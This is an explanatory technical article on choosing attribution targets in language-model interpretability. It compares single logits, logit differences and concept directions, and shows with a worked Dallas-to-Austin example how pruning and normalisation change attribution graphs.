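# Choosing the target of an attribution: single logits, logit differences and concept directions

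## What an attribution is and what its target does

A language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every possible next piece of text. An attribution takes one number that the model computed, called the target, and divides it among the inputs or internal parts that produced it. If the target is the score of the word "Austin", the attribution gives each part a share of that score, and the shares add up to the score exactly or roughly, depending on the method. A part with a large share is a driver of the target.

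The analyst has to choose the target of an attribution, because nothing in the model determines it. On a single prompt, a model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and many other internal numbers, and the target can be any one of these or a combination of several. Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right continuation is Austin. Dallas is wrong, but the wording of the question suggests it, because it appears in the prompt and is a city in the right state. A wrong answer of this kind is called an attractor. An analyst who wants to know where "Austin" came from could divide up Austin's score, Austin's lead over Dallas, or some internal measure of how far the model had moved towards naming a state capital. These three numbers can have different causes.

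### From text to scores

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents that token. Each layer then reads the vector and adds to it the outputs of its attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The residual stream is the resulting running sum of the embedding and every output added so far.

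After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream at the final position (the normalisation step) and takes its dot product with one learned vector per vocabulary token, that token's unembedding vector. The result is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If every logit rises by the same amount, the extra factor cancels and no probability changes. A raw logit of 14 therefore means little until one knows what the other tokens scored, and for this reason analysts often use the mean-centred logit, which is the token's logit minus the average over the vocabulary. The formula also implies that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. A logit difference of 2 between Austin and Dallas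 makes Austin about 7.4 times as probable as Dallas, whatever the rest of the vocabulary is doing.

The simplest attribution inside a transformer relies on the final residual stream being a sum, so that its dot product with a vector is the sum of the separate dot products. If the analyst holds the normalisation factor at its value on this prompt, the dot product of one attention head's output with Austin's unembedding vector gives that head's direct contribution to Austin's logit. The contributions of all heads, all MLPs and the embedding add up to the full logit. The target enters only through Austin's unembedding vector, so replacing that vector with another can change every contribution even though the model's computation is the same.

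### Tokens, components and features

An attribution can divide its target among parts of several sizes. The coarsest parts are the tokens of the prompt, so that Austin's score is divided among "capital", "state", "Dallas" and the other tokens. Software for this has existed for years. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) name Inseq for text models and Captum for any kind of input. Attribution to input tokens leaves out the steps in between, so it cannot show whether the model used the concept of Texas to reach Austin.

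Attribution to components divides the target among attention heads and MLPs. The direct contributions above are one way to do this, but they miss a head whose only role is to feed a later MLP. To catch indirect effects, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the prompt and on an altered prompt, perhaps with a city from another state in place of Dallas, then copy one internal activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster approximation that covers every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass. It takes the gradient of a chosen metric with respect to each activation and multiplies it by the difference in that activation between the two runs. The metric is the target of the attribution, and researchers must choose it before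 they can compute the gradient.

Heads and MLPs are still large units, and each plays many unrelated roles. Individual neurons are smaller but tend to fire for several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Much recent work therefore attributes to features. A feature is a sparsely active unit, usually learned by an auxiliary network, that often matches a concept a person can describe.

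The auxiliary network that matters most here is the transcoder. It reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's output by way of a much wider layer in which most units are zero at any moment:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, f is an activation function with no negative outputs, and each entry of z is one feature. Training penalises both bad predictions and too many active features. The layer z is often 32 or more times as wide as h, according to Hanna and colleagues, which leaves room for one concept per feature. Each feature has a decoder vector, its column in W_dec, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later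 ones. This gives sparser graphs but takes more compute to train.

People label a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and the tokens whose logits its decoder vector raises or lowers. These labels are guesses and are sometimes wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first concluded from text examples that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

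Features of this kind may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders (which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input), and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. A neuron-level attribution also needs a target.

### How to build an attribution graph

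An attribution graph shows why a feature was active, which the feature's direct contribution to a logit does not. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the target, and its edges give the linear effect of each node on later ones. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current form of the method in March 2025 and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The *circuit-tracer* library made it available for open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

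The construction begins by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders. The result, called a replacement model, is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To match the original on one particular prompt, the analyst adds an error term at each MLP position, equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The analyst also fixes the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each head reads from each earlier position) and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. This local replacement model reproduces the original's outputs exactly, but only for that prompt.

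Fixing those quantities makes every direct effect between nodes linear, at the price of leaving unexplained why the heads attended where they did. The edge from a source feature s to a later node t then has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function, up to constant terms, so each feature has an attribution of its own with that input as the target.

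Error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which send edges forward but receive none, and which no one can label. This is tolerable on an ordinary prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also examined a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling. They found that almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

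The target is the node at the top of the graph. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the most explicit recipe for attaching it. They subtract the mean unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from the token's unembedding vector and insert the result as a gradient at the final residual stream. One backward pass then yields a gradient at every earlier node, and that gradient times the node's output vector is the node's direct effect on the target. Because the mean vector is subtracted, these effects explain the logit for Austin relative to the vocabulary's mean logit. Starting the same procedure from a feature's input vector gives the edges into that feature.

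By default, *circuit-tracer* attributes from several tokens at once. It selects the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. A graph for the Dallas prompt may therefore contain a node for Austin and nodes for a few other likely tokens. Each of these tokens is a separate target, and *circuit-tracer* does not subtract their logits from one another.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning, the removal of nodes and edges with little influence on the target. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these shares in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

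A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's score is its influence on the logit nodes, weighted by their probabilities. The algorithm keeps the top nodes that together hold 80% of the influence, then the edges that hold 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and other groups set them differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes first keeping the 4,096 most influential features, then applying thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. Because the algorithm discards signs, a feature that strongly suppresses Austin ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it. Readers have to check the signed edges to see which effect a feature has.

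An edge between two features depends on their activations and on the fixed weights between them, so changing the target doesn't change the edge's weight. It does change the edges that run into the target, which changes the influence scores and so which features survive pruning. Two graphs of the same prompt with different targets can therefore show largely different features without contradicting each other.

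In a 2025 overview by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of the small open model Gemma-2-2B on a close variant of the Dallas prompt. In the graph, "Texas" features lead to "say Austin" features, along with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Such a graph is a hypothesis about the model, since the transcoders may have learned a different route to the same outputs. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and running the model again to see what changes. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect on the second of ablating the first. This is high enough to make the graphs worth reading, but they still need to be tested.

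### Three questions and their targets

The simplest question about the Dallas prompt is why the model scored "Austin" highly. The target for this question is a single logit, usually mean-centred in practice, which is the default in attribution graphs.

An analyst may instead want to know why the model answered Austin rather than Dallas. The target is then the logit difference, Austin's logit minus Dallas's, and the vector injected at the final residual stream is Austin's unembedding vector minus Dallas's. Dallas, the alternative, is called the foil. It is also the attractor here, but Houston or Sacramento could be the foil instead, and each would change the question. *circuit-tracer* accepts logit differences as targets because it can attribute from any function of the logits.

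The word "foil" comes from philosophy, where it refers to the Q in questions of the form "why P rather than Q". Peter Lipton's account of these questions in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its causes. But every event has far too many causes, and people cite only a few of them. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* uses a famine in India to show how changing the foil can change which cause explains the same event. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought; the government's failure to build up food reserves may explain that.

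Lipton concludes that an explanation of a contrast must cite a cause that made the difference between the effect and the foil. Often this is a cause of the effect that has no counterpart for the foil. In his example, an invitation from Monash University explains why an academic went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too. The parallel with logits is fairly close. A feature that raises the logits of all city names equally also raises Dallas's, so it cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. The parallel is imperfect because an invitation is either present or absent, while features contribute by degrees. Lipton also leaves open what to do when several differences pull in opposite directions. A logit difference adds them with their signs, which is convenient but gives no reason to think the sum is what anyone wanted explained.

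Philosophers still disagree about whether all explanations are implicitly contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes both positions, as well as a compatibilist view that the disagreement is only linguistic. An analyst can choose a single logit or a logit difference as the target without taking a side.

The remaining question is why the model moved towards this kind of answer, such as a state capital or something in Texas. No single token's logit can represent a kind of answer, so the target is the dot product of the residual stream with a concept direction, a vector in the model's activation space that the analyst takes to represent the concept. One way to find such a vector is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the concept is present.

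In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build attribution graphs that keep the transcoders and linear edges but replace the next-token logit with the probe's score, θ·x, where θ is the concept direction and x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Their motivating example is a neutral report about harassment that quotes a toxic message, which a model may continue with the harmless word "removed". A graph for "removed" traces how the model arrived at that word, but does not directly trace how it detected that the quoted message was toxic. A concept direction for toxicity provides a target for tracing that. The score can come from a middle layer, before any token has a logit, so the analyst has to choose a layer and a position as well as a direction.

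## How the target enters the calculation, with one example worked four ways

A single logit, a logit difference and a concept score are all dot products of the residual stream with some vector, so choosing a target comes down to choosing that vector. Write x for the final residual stream at the last position of the prompt and d for the vector. Leaving the final normalisation aside for a moment, the target is d · x, and d is one of the following:

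| Target | Vector d |
|---|---|
| Raw logit of token t | u_t |
| Mean-centred logit of token t | u_t − ū |
| Logit difference between t and the foil f | u_t − u_f |
| Concept score | c |

Here u_t and u_f are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, ū is the mean unembedding vector over the vocabulary, and c is the direction the analyst has found for the concept. In this example the concept score also uses the final residual stream, which makes the four targets easy to compare.

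Subtracting two raw logits gives the same target as subtracting two centred ones, because the mean vector cancels: (u_t − ū) − (u_f − ū) = u_t − u_f. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the vector u_t − u_f in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study why a model produced a wrong token in a benchmark task instead of one that would have led to a correct answer.

If source s wrote the vector w_s into the residual stream, its direct contribution to the target is

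contribution of s = d · w_s

A source's contribution is positive if the angle between its vector w_s and d is less than 90 degrees, and negative if the angle is greater. If w_s is perpendicular to d, the source contributes nothing to this target, even if w_s is long or the source contributes a lot to another target.

In an attribution graph, many sources sit at earlier positions in the prompt, and their vectors reach the last position only through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues handle this with a matrix J, which carries a vector from the layer and position where a source wrote it to the layer and position of the target. The contribution becomes d · (J w_s). The target direction d still enters only once, in the final dot product, which is why software for attribution graphs can accept almost any target. Hanna and colleagues' documentation for *circuit-tracer* includes a demonstration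 of custom targets, which may be specific logits or directions.

### What to do about the final normalisation

The final rescaling is commonly layer normalisation, in which the model subtracts the average of x's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Subtracting the average and multiplying by fixed weights are linear, so the analyst can absorb them into d. The division is harder to handle because every source affects σ.

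The usual solution is to hold σ at its value on the prompt and move the scaling into the vector. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, define the direction for a token's centred logit as

d_t = (g / σ) ⊙ (u_t − ū)

where g is the vector of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each component's credit is then its output dotted with d_t. The same factor belongs in front of u_t for a raw logit and in front of u_t − u_f for a difference. Whether it belongs in front of c depends on how the analyst found the concept direction. A direction found in normalised activations needs the factor, and one found in the unnormalised residual stream does not.

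With σ frozen, the contributions add up to the target, except for a constant if the normalisation has a learned bias. The exact gradient at x, which also differentiates through σ, gives contributions that add up to zero whatever the size of the logit, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add for numerical stability. This is because doubling every entry of x also doubles σ, which leaves the logits unchanged.

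Freezing σ does discard something real. Suppose a source adds a small vector v to the stream. Ignoring the learned weights and the subtraction of the average, the target changes by

(1/σ) · [ d · v − (d · x)(x · v) / |x|² ]

The frozen calculation keeps d · v and drops the second term, which is the effect of v on σ. A vector that lengthens x shrinks every score a little, and the frozen calculation leaves this effect out of the vector's attribution. The dropped term is proportional to d · x, the target before scaling, so it is larger for a raw logit of 14 than for a logit difference of 1.5.

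All the sources on a prompt share one value of σ at the last position, so its size cannot change their order. Freezing σ can cause errors, however, when an analyst uses contributions to predict what will happen if a source changes. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, and that a layer may reduce the influence of old information by writing new information at a larger scale. A graph with frozen denominators leaves this out. They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the results agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over later layers, most of all in the size of the effects, and they suspect that the frozen denominators are the reason. Their comparison involves the normalisation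 steps throughout the model, not just the final one.

### Why contributions can be subtracted

Once the analyst has frozen σ and the attention patterns, the vector that each source delivers to the final residual stream is fixed. The dot product is linear, so for any two vectors d₁ and d₂ and any numbers α and β,

(α d₁ + β d₂) · w_s = α (d₁ · w_s) + β (d₂ · w_s)

Setting d₁ = u_t, d₂ = u_f, α = 1 and β = −1 gives the result that matters most here:

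contribution of s to the difference = contribution of s to t's logit − contribution of s to f's logit

An analyst who already has complete attributions for Austin and for Dallas can subtract the second from the first to get the attribution for Austin minus Dallas, without running the model again. A source's contribution to a centred logit is its contribution to the raw logit minus its average contribution to all the logits in the vocabulary. If c is the average unembedding vector of state capitals minus that of other cities, each source's contribution to the concept is the average of its contributions to many logit differences.

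The rule covers only targets that are linear in the residual stream, which excludes log-probabilities because they are not linear in the logits. The attribution method must also be linear. Chen and colleagues pass credit backwards between components in proportion to each one's share. They set a lower limit on the denominator of that share, to stop credit from growing without bound when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and divide the final token scores by the total positive credit. The effects of the limit and the division both depend on the target, so the difference between two of their token attributions need not equal the attribution of the difference.

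### One invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. A model is given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and five active features contribute directly to the output without influencing one another. The concept direction represents "capital rather than other city".

Four of the features have labels: "a city name comes next", "Texas", "say a capital" and "Dallas". Each raises some logits and lowers others, and its average contribution over the vocabulary is zero. The remaining feature raises every logit by 3, so its average is also 3 and centring removes its contribution completely.

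Pruning ranks the features by absolute contribution and keeps the fewest that together reach 80% of the total. The table includes the logit for Dallas because we need it to compute the logit difference.

| Feature | Dallas, raw logit | Austin, raw logit | Austin, centred logit | Austin minus Dallas | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A city name comes next" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "Texas" | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
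| "Say a capital" | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Raises every logit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of absolute values | 12 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 80% of that total | | 10 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.16 |
| Features kept | | city, Texas, uniform | city, Texas, capital | capital, Dallas | capital |

The signed contributions add up to 12.5 for Austin and 11 for Dallas. If nothing else contributed, Austin's logit would be 1.5 higher, making Austin about 4.5 times as probable as Dallas.

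The city feature, the "Texas" feature and the uniform feature together contribute exactly 10 to the raw logit, or 80% of the total. The uniform feature is among these three even though it changes no probability, and it displaces "say a capital", the only one of the five features that clearly favours Austin over Dallas.

Centring sets the uniform feature's contribution to zero. The city feature and "Texas" now supply only 7 of the required 7.6, so the list also includes "say a capital". These three features reasonably explain why Austin scored far above the average token, but the city feature and "Texas" support Dallas almost as strongly.

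Centring removes what a source adds to every token on one prompt, but a source that adds to one token on every prompt can still take a large share of the credit. Chen and colleagues studied the 2019 model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that occurs once. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, much as a constant term would. Chen and colleagues saw this only when they compared the prompts with matched ones that lacked the task.

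In the logit difference, the city feature cancels exactly. "Texas" falls from 3 to 0.5 because it raises Austin by 3 and Dallas by 2.5. It now makes up 11% of the total absolute contribution, and "say a capital" and "Dallas" cover the other 89%, so "Texas" drops off the list. "Say a capital" rises from 2 to 2.5 because it lowers Dallas as well as raising Austin. The "Dallas" feature changes sign, from 0.5 to −1.5, because it adds 0.5 to Austin's logit and 2 to Dallas's. It correctly counts as supporting Austin when the target is Austin's logit and as working against Austin when the target is the lead over Dallas.

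"Texas" helps explain why the model answered Austin rather than Sacramento, which a comparison of Austin with Dallas does not measure. Its absence from that comparison is therefore not evidence that the model found Austin without identifying the state.

"Say a capital" contributes 2.4 of the total concept score of 2.7. The numbers in this column are not logits, and doubling the length of c would double every one of them. Comparing 2.4 with the 2.5 in the neighbouring column is therefore meaningless. Only the signs and the shares within the column are meaningful.

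### Sources that return by an indirect route

Real graphs have many edges between features, which the example leaves out. Suppose that half of the input to "say a capital" came from "Texas". With the difference as the target, "Texas" would have its direct share of 0.11 plus half of the 0.56 that belongs to "say a capital". Its total influence would be 0.39, more than the 0.33 of the "Dallas" feature. The graph of Gemma-2-2B that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe has a route of this kind.

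Tan and colleagues use a logit difference partly because it removes shared computation that has no bearing on the failure. This is true of a source that directly changes both logits by the same amount. But an earlier source that affects both tokens stays in the graph wherever its later effects on them differ, and it should stay, because it then helps explain the gap between the logits.

These indirect effects matter in practice. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence along all paths predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. The test covered the whole distribution, so it did not measure how well influence predicts the gap between two particular tokens.

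### Pruning breaks the subtraction rule

Subtraction works on complete attributions and fails on pruned ones. The pruning algorithm replaces each signed contribution with its share of the absolute total:

r_s = |d · w_s| / Σ_j |d · w_j|

The influence scores of all the nodes are then r (I − F)⁻¹, where r is the row of these shares and F holds the corresponding shares for edges between earlier nodes. The target affects the scores only through r, which is not linear in d because it uses absolute values and divides by a different total for each target. For example, "say a capital" contributes 2 to Austin and −0.5 to Dallas, so it contributes 2.5 to the difference, but the absolute values differ by only 1.5. The cut-off is a further nonlinear step, since it keeps some features whole and deletes the rest.

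In the example, pruning before subtracting reduces Austin's lead over Dallas from 1.5 to 0.5. Pruning the centred attribution for Austin leaves the city feature at 4, "Texas" at 3 and "say a capital" at 2. Pruning Dallas's by the same rule leaves the city feature at 4, "Texas" at 2.5 and "Dallas" at 2. Subtracting the second list from the first gives 0.5 for "Texas", 2 for "say a capital" and −2 for "Dallas", so the two main features, "say a capital" and "Dallas", look equally strong. The pruning deleted the 0.5 that "say a capital" takes away from Dallas and the 0.5 that "Dallas" adds to Austin. Each was small in its own list, but together they make up two thirds of the true lead. An analyst who wants a difference should therefore subtract before pruning.

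Taking shares also hides the size of the target. The shares add up to 1 whether Austin leads by 5 or by 0.01, so a near tie can produce as full a graph as a clear preference. Tan and colleagues avoid this by dropping everything with relevance below a fixed threshold, so their graphs shrink when there is little to explain. However, a fixed threshold is still nonlinear, as a percentage is.

Small details of the rule can decide what a short list contains. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the example, this would leave "say a capital" as the only driver of the difference and remove "Dallas", the one feature that worked against the answer. Their published pseudocode takes absolute values, but it keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it leaves out the node that crosses it. The difference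 would then keep only "say a capital", and the concept score would keep nothing, because its first feature already accounts for 89%. Leaving out one node hardly matters in a graph with thousands of them.

The threshold matters at any size. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report graphs of 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 137 at 0.9, 55 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% brings "Texas" back into the graph for the logit difference. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant to the target. It is safer to compare the feature's unpruned contributions under both targets.

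On long prompts, even the graph before pruning can depend on the target. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save computation by starting from the outputs and tracing back only from the features that have the most influence so far. *circuit-tracer* also limits the number of feature nodes, by default to 7,500 according to the documentation from Hanna and colleagues. Two targets may therefore produce graphs that trace different features. The direct contributions are unaffected, because the first backward pass from an output covers every source.

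### Two output nodes do not make a contrast

A default attribution graph often contains Austin and Dallas as separate output nodes. The pruning algorithm adds each feature's shares of the two outputs, weighted by probability, without subtracting one from the other, so the graph doesn't explain why the model preferred one city to the other.

In the example, with centred logits and no other tokens, Austin has a weight of 0.82 and Dallas 0.18. The pooled scores are 0.43 for the city feature, 0.31 for "Texas", 0.18 for "say a capital" and 0.08 for "Dallas". The 80% rule keeps the first three, which is the same list as for Austin alone. The two highest-scoring features, the city feature and "Texas", contribute 0 and 0.5 to the logit difference. The rule drops "Dallas", which accounts for a third of the total absolute contribution to that difference.

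With equal weights, "Dallas" would narrowly outrank "say a capital" and take the last place on the list, but the city feature and "Texas" would still come first. Neither weighting gives the pair of features that the logit difference picks out. Shares are never negative, so adding them cannot cancel anything, and a feature that raises both cities gets credit for both. The pooled graph is useful for seeing what supports the likely answers as a group. To contrast the two cities, the analyst has to return to the signed edges and subtract each feature's edge into Dallas from its edge into Austin, before pruning removes any of them.

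## Attributing to a single token's score

A single token's score is the right target when a question about an answer involves no rival answer, such as whether a model works out the state on its way from Dallas to Austin, or how it builds an acronym from a name it has never seen. Attributing to this score credits everything that raised it, including sources that also raised other tokens' scores. Ameisen and colleagues used it to study how their 18-layer model correctly shortened the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, to NDAG. They traced back from the single token that completes the acronym and found separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote the matching letter.

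The analyst has to check which token carries the answer. One model uses a separate "Caps Lock" token to produce capitals, so the target for the answer "DAG" was the logit of "dag". The top prediction may also not be worth explaining. Chen and colleagues sampled ordinary sentences for GPT-2 small and found that two thirds of the model's top predictions were newlines and punctuation, which become more likely as the context is destroyed. They therefore kept only sentences where the top prediction was a word with a probability of at least 0.1.

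After choosing a token, one can attribute to any of four versions of its score: the raw logit, the mean-centred logit, the log-probability or the probability.

### Raw and centred logits

Adding the same number c to every logit changes no probability, because the factor e^c cancels in the softmax. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not determine c, and every raw logit contains an arbitrary offset. Centring the logits by subtracting their mean removes this offset, because the mean also rises by c.

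In GPT-2 small, this offset is much larger than the logit differences that matter. Chen and colleagues report raw logits of around −100 for the target tokens, even though these were the model's top predictions. They tested AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, on these targets. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the target's value backwards through the network and conserves the total, so the relevance scores of the input tokens add up to the target. With a target near −100, the total relevance was negative on 99.5% of examples.

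To test the attributions, they deleted the input tokens' embeddings one after another, once starting from the most relevant token and once from the least relevant, and recorded the target's probability at each step. A ranking passes if the probability falls faster when the most relevant tokens are deleted first. A random ranking passed on 49% of 300 sentences. AttnLRP passed on 6% with the raw logit as its target and on 99% with the centred logit. A result so far below chance means that the ranking was informative but reversed. Presumably the input tokens that contributed most to the prediction also carried most of the negative offset, and so were ranked last. AttnLRP's own software library includes a warning about the same problem in a comment in its GPT-2 code.

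The deletion test detects inverted rankings well but is poor evidence that an attribution explains one particular token. Chen and colleagues also ran Information Flow Routes, a method whose scores do not depend on the target token. It passed on 99% of sentences, and its average gap between the two deletion curves was 0.084, compared with 0.085 for the best method.

The offset can reorder the list in a linear attribution too, as the uniform feature did in the invented example. Centring takes one subtraction, so there is little reason to use a raw logit. The same caution applies to measuring the effect of an ablation. Chen and colleagues recorded probabilities in their test because a raw logit can move in the opposite direction to the token's probability.

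They also write that, after centring, a component's contribution measures how much it raises the target's probability. This is only roughly right, because the vocabulary average counts every token equally and nearly all of those tokens have almost no chance of appearing. A source can raise Austin's score by more than the average token's and still make Austin less probable, if it raises a strong rival's score even more, as the "Dallas" feature did in the invented example.

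### Log-probability and probability

The log-probability does follow the model's actual prediction. It is

log p_t = z_t − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Holding the final normalisation fixed and absorbing it into the unembedding vectors, the gradient with respect to the final residual stream is

∇ log p_t = u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j

The offset cancels here as well, because the probabilities add up to 1. The only difference from the centred logit is in the average that is subtracted: each token now counts in proportion to its probability. Token t is part of that average, and separating it out gives

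∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) · [ u_t − Σ_{j≠t} q_j u_j ], where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t)

Here q_j is the probability of token j given that the model does not produce t. A log-probability target is therefore a contrast between the token and the model's own alternatives, weighted by how likely each one is. If only t and one foil f have any appreciable probability p and 1 − p, the expression reduces to

(1 − p)(u_t − u_f)

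which is the direction for the logit difference multiplied by a number between 0 and 1.

The model's alternatives may not be the ones the analyst has in mind. For Gemma-2-2B on the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues report a probability of 0.441 for "Austin", followed by "not" at 0.077, "the" at 0.053, "Texas" at 0.041 and "Fort" at 0.036. "Not" and "the" together make up 23% of the probability that does not go to "Austin". "Dallas" is not in the top five, so its share of that remainder is at most about 6%. An attribution to the log-probability of "Austin" would partly explain why the model named a city at once instead of continuing with another construction, but it would explain little about why the city was not Dallas.

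The gradient of the probability itself is p_t times the gradient of the log-probability. With two live tokens it is p(1 − p)(u_t − u_f). Both factors depend heavily on how confident the model is:

| Probability p of the token | Factor for log-probability, 1 − p | Factor for probability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

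When the token's probability is close to 1, both gradients almost vanish. The probability's gradient also almost vanishes when the token's probability is close to 0, so the probability is a bad target for finding out why a model avoided a word.

On a single prompt the factor is the same for every source, so it changes neither the ranking nor any pruning rule based on percentages. But when an analyst averages attributions over many prompts, the prompts on which the model is most confident count for almost nothing. Similarly, pruning at a fixed cut-off leaves the graphs for confident predictions empty.

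Small gradients also predict the effect of ablation poorly. Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probability, the target token has p = 0.99 (a logit difference of 4.6), and a feature contributes 5 to that difference. The gradient predicts that removing the feature will lower the probability by about 0.05. Removing it actually lowers the difference to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, a fall of 0.59. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the softmax curve is nearly flat at p = 0.99. A logit target avoids this problem because the forecast of 5 is exact in the linear approximation.

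The contributions to a log-probability also don't add up to the log-probability. Apart from constants, their sum is z_t − Σ_j p_j z_j, which equals the log-probability plus the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). When the model confidently predicts token t, both terms are close to zero, so there is almost nothing to attribute.

The mean-centred logit is therefore the better default for finding what supports a token. The log-probability makes sense when the analyst cares about what the model would otherwise have produced but has no particular foil in mind. This holds only if the model is reasonably uncertain and the analyst checks which alternatives are weighted most heavily.

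### What attribution graphs use by default

By default, *circuit-tracer* selects the most likely output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. A graph therefore has a single output token only if the top token has a probability of at least 0.95.

Gemma's prediction on the Dallas prompt is far from that. The five tokens listed above cover 65% of the probability, and none of the next five can have more than 3.6%, so ten tokens cover at most 83%. The limit of ten therefore applies, and the graph has output nodes for "not" and "the" as well as for "Austin". Because pruning weights these nodes by probability, "Austin" would get between 53% and 68% of the total weight. The rest goes to other tokens, so a feature with no bearing on "Austin" can survive pruning because it promotes "not". The analyst can avoid this by requesting a single output token. The documentation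 from Hanna and colleagues lists both the maximum number of tokens and the 95% threshold as adjustable settings.

In their study of neurons, Arora and colleagues instead use the sum of the five highest logits as the target. The logits have equal weights, so the correct answer supplies one term in five however probable it is. The sum also keeps the arbitrary offset, because adding c to every logit raises the target by 5c. They keep a neuron only if its attribution is at least 0.5% of the target, so the offset affects both the neurons' attributions and the threshold. If the target is positive, this rule also discards every neuron that lowers the sum of the five logits.

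### The published findings on Dallas and Austin

Anthropic's researchers first traced this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of that work, describes a graph in which the model first determines that Dallas is in Texas and then predicts Austin from "say a capital" and "Texas". The researchers used the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, so they attributed to the logits of likely output tokens rather than to the difference between two cities' logits. They also intervened on the model, and Hanna and colleagues report that the results indicated that the Texas node determined which state's capital the model output.

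Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with *circuit-tracer*. They found Texas features at the position of the word "Dallas" and a group they labelled "capital cities / say a capital city" at the last position. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a California node in the corresponding place.

They then went back to the Dallas prompt and, in layers 16 to 21, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original value. Sacramento became the top prediction with a probability of 0.303, and Austin fell from 0.441 to 0.087. "San", presumably the start of another Californian city's name, came second with 0.112. The swap seems to have changed the state without fully preserving the requirement to name a capital.

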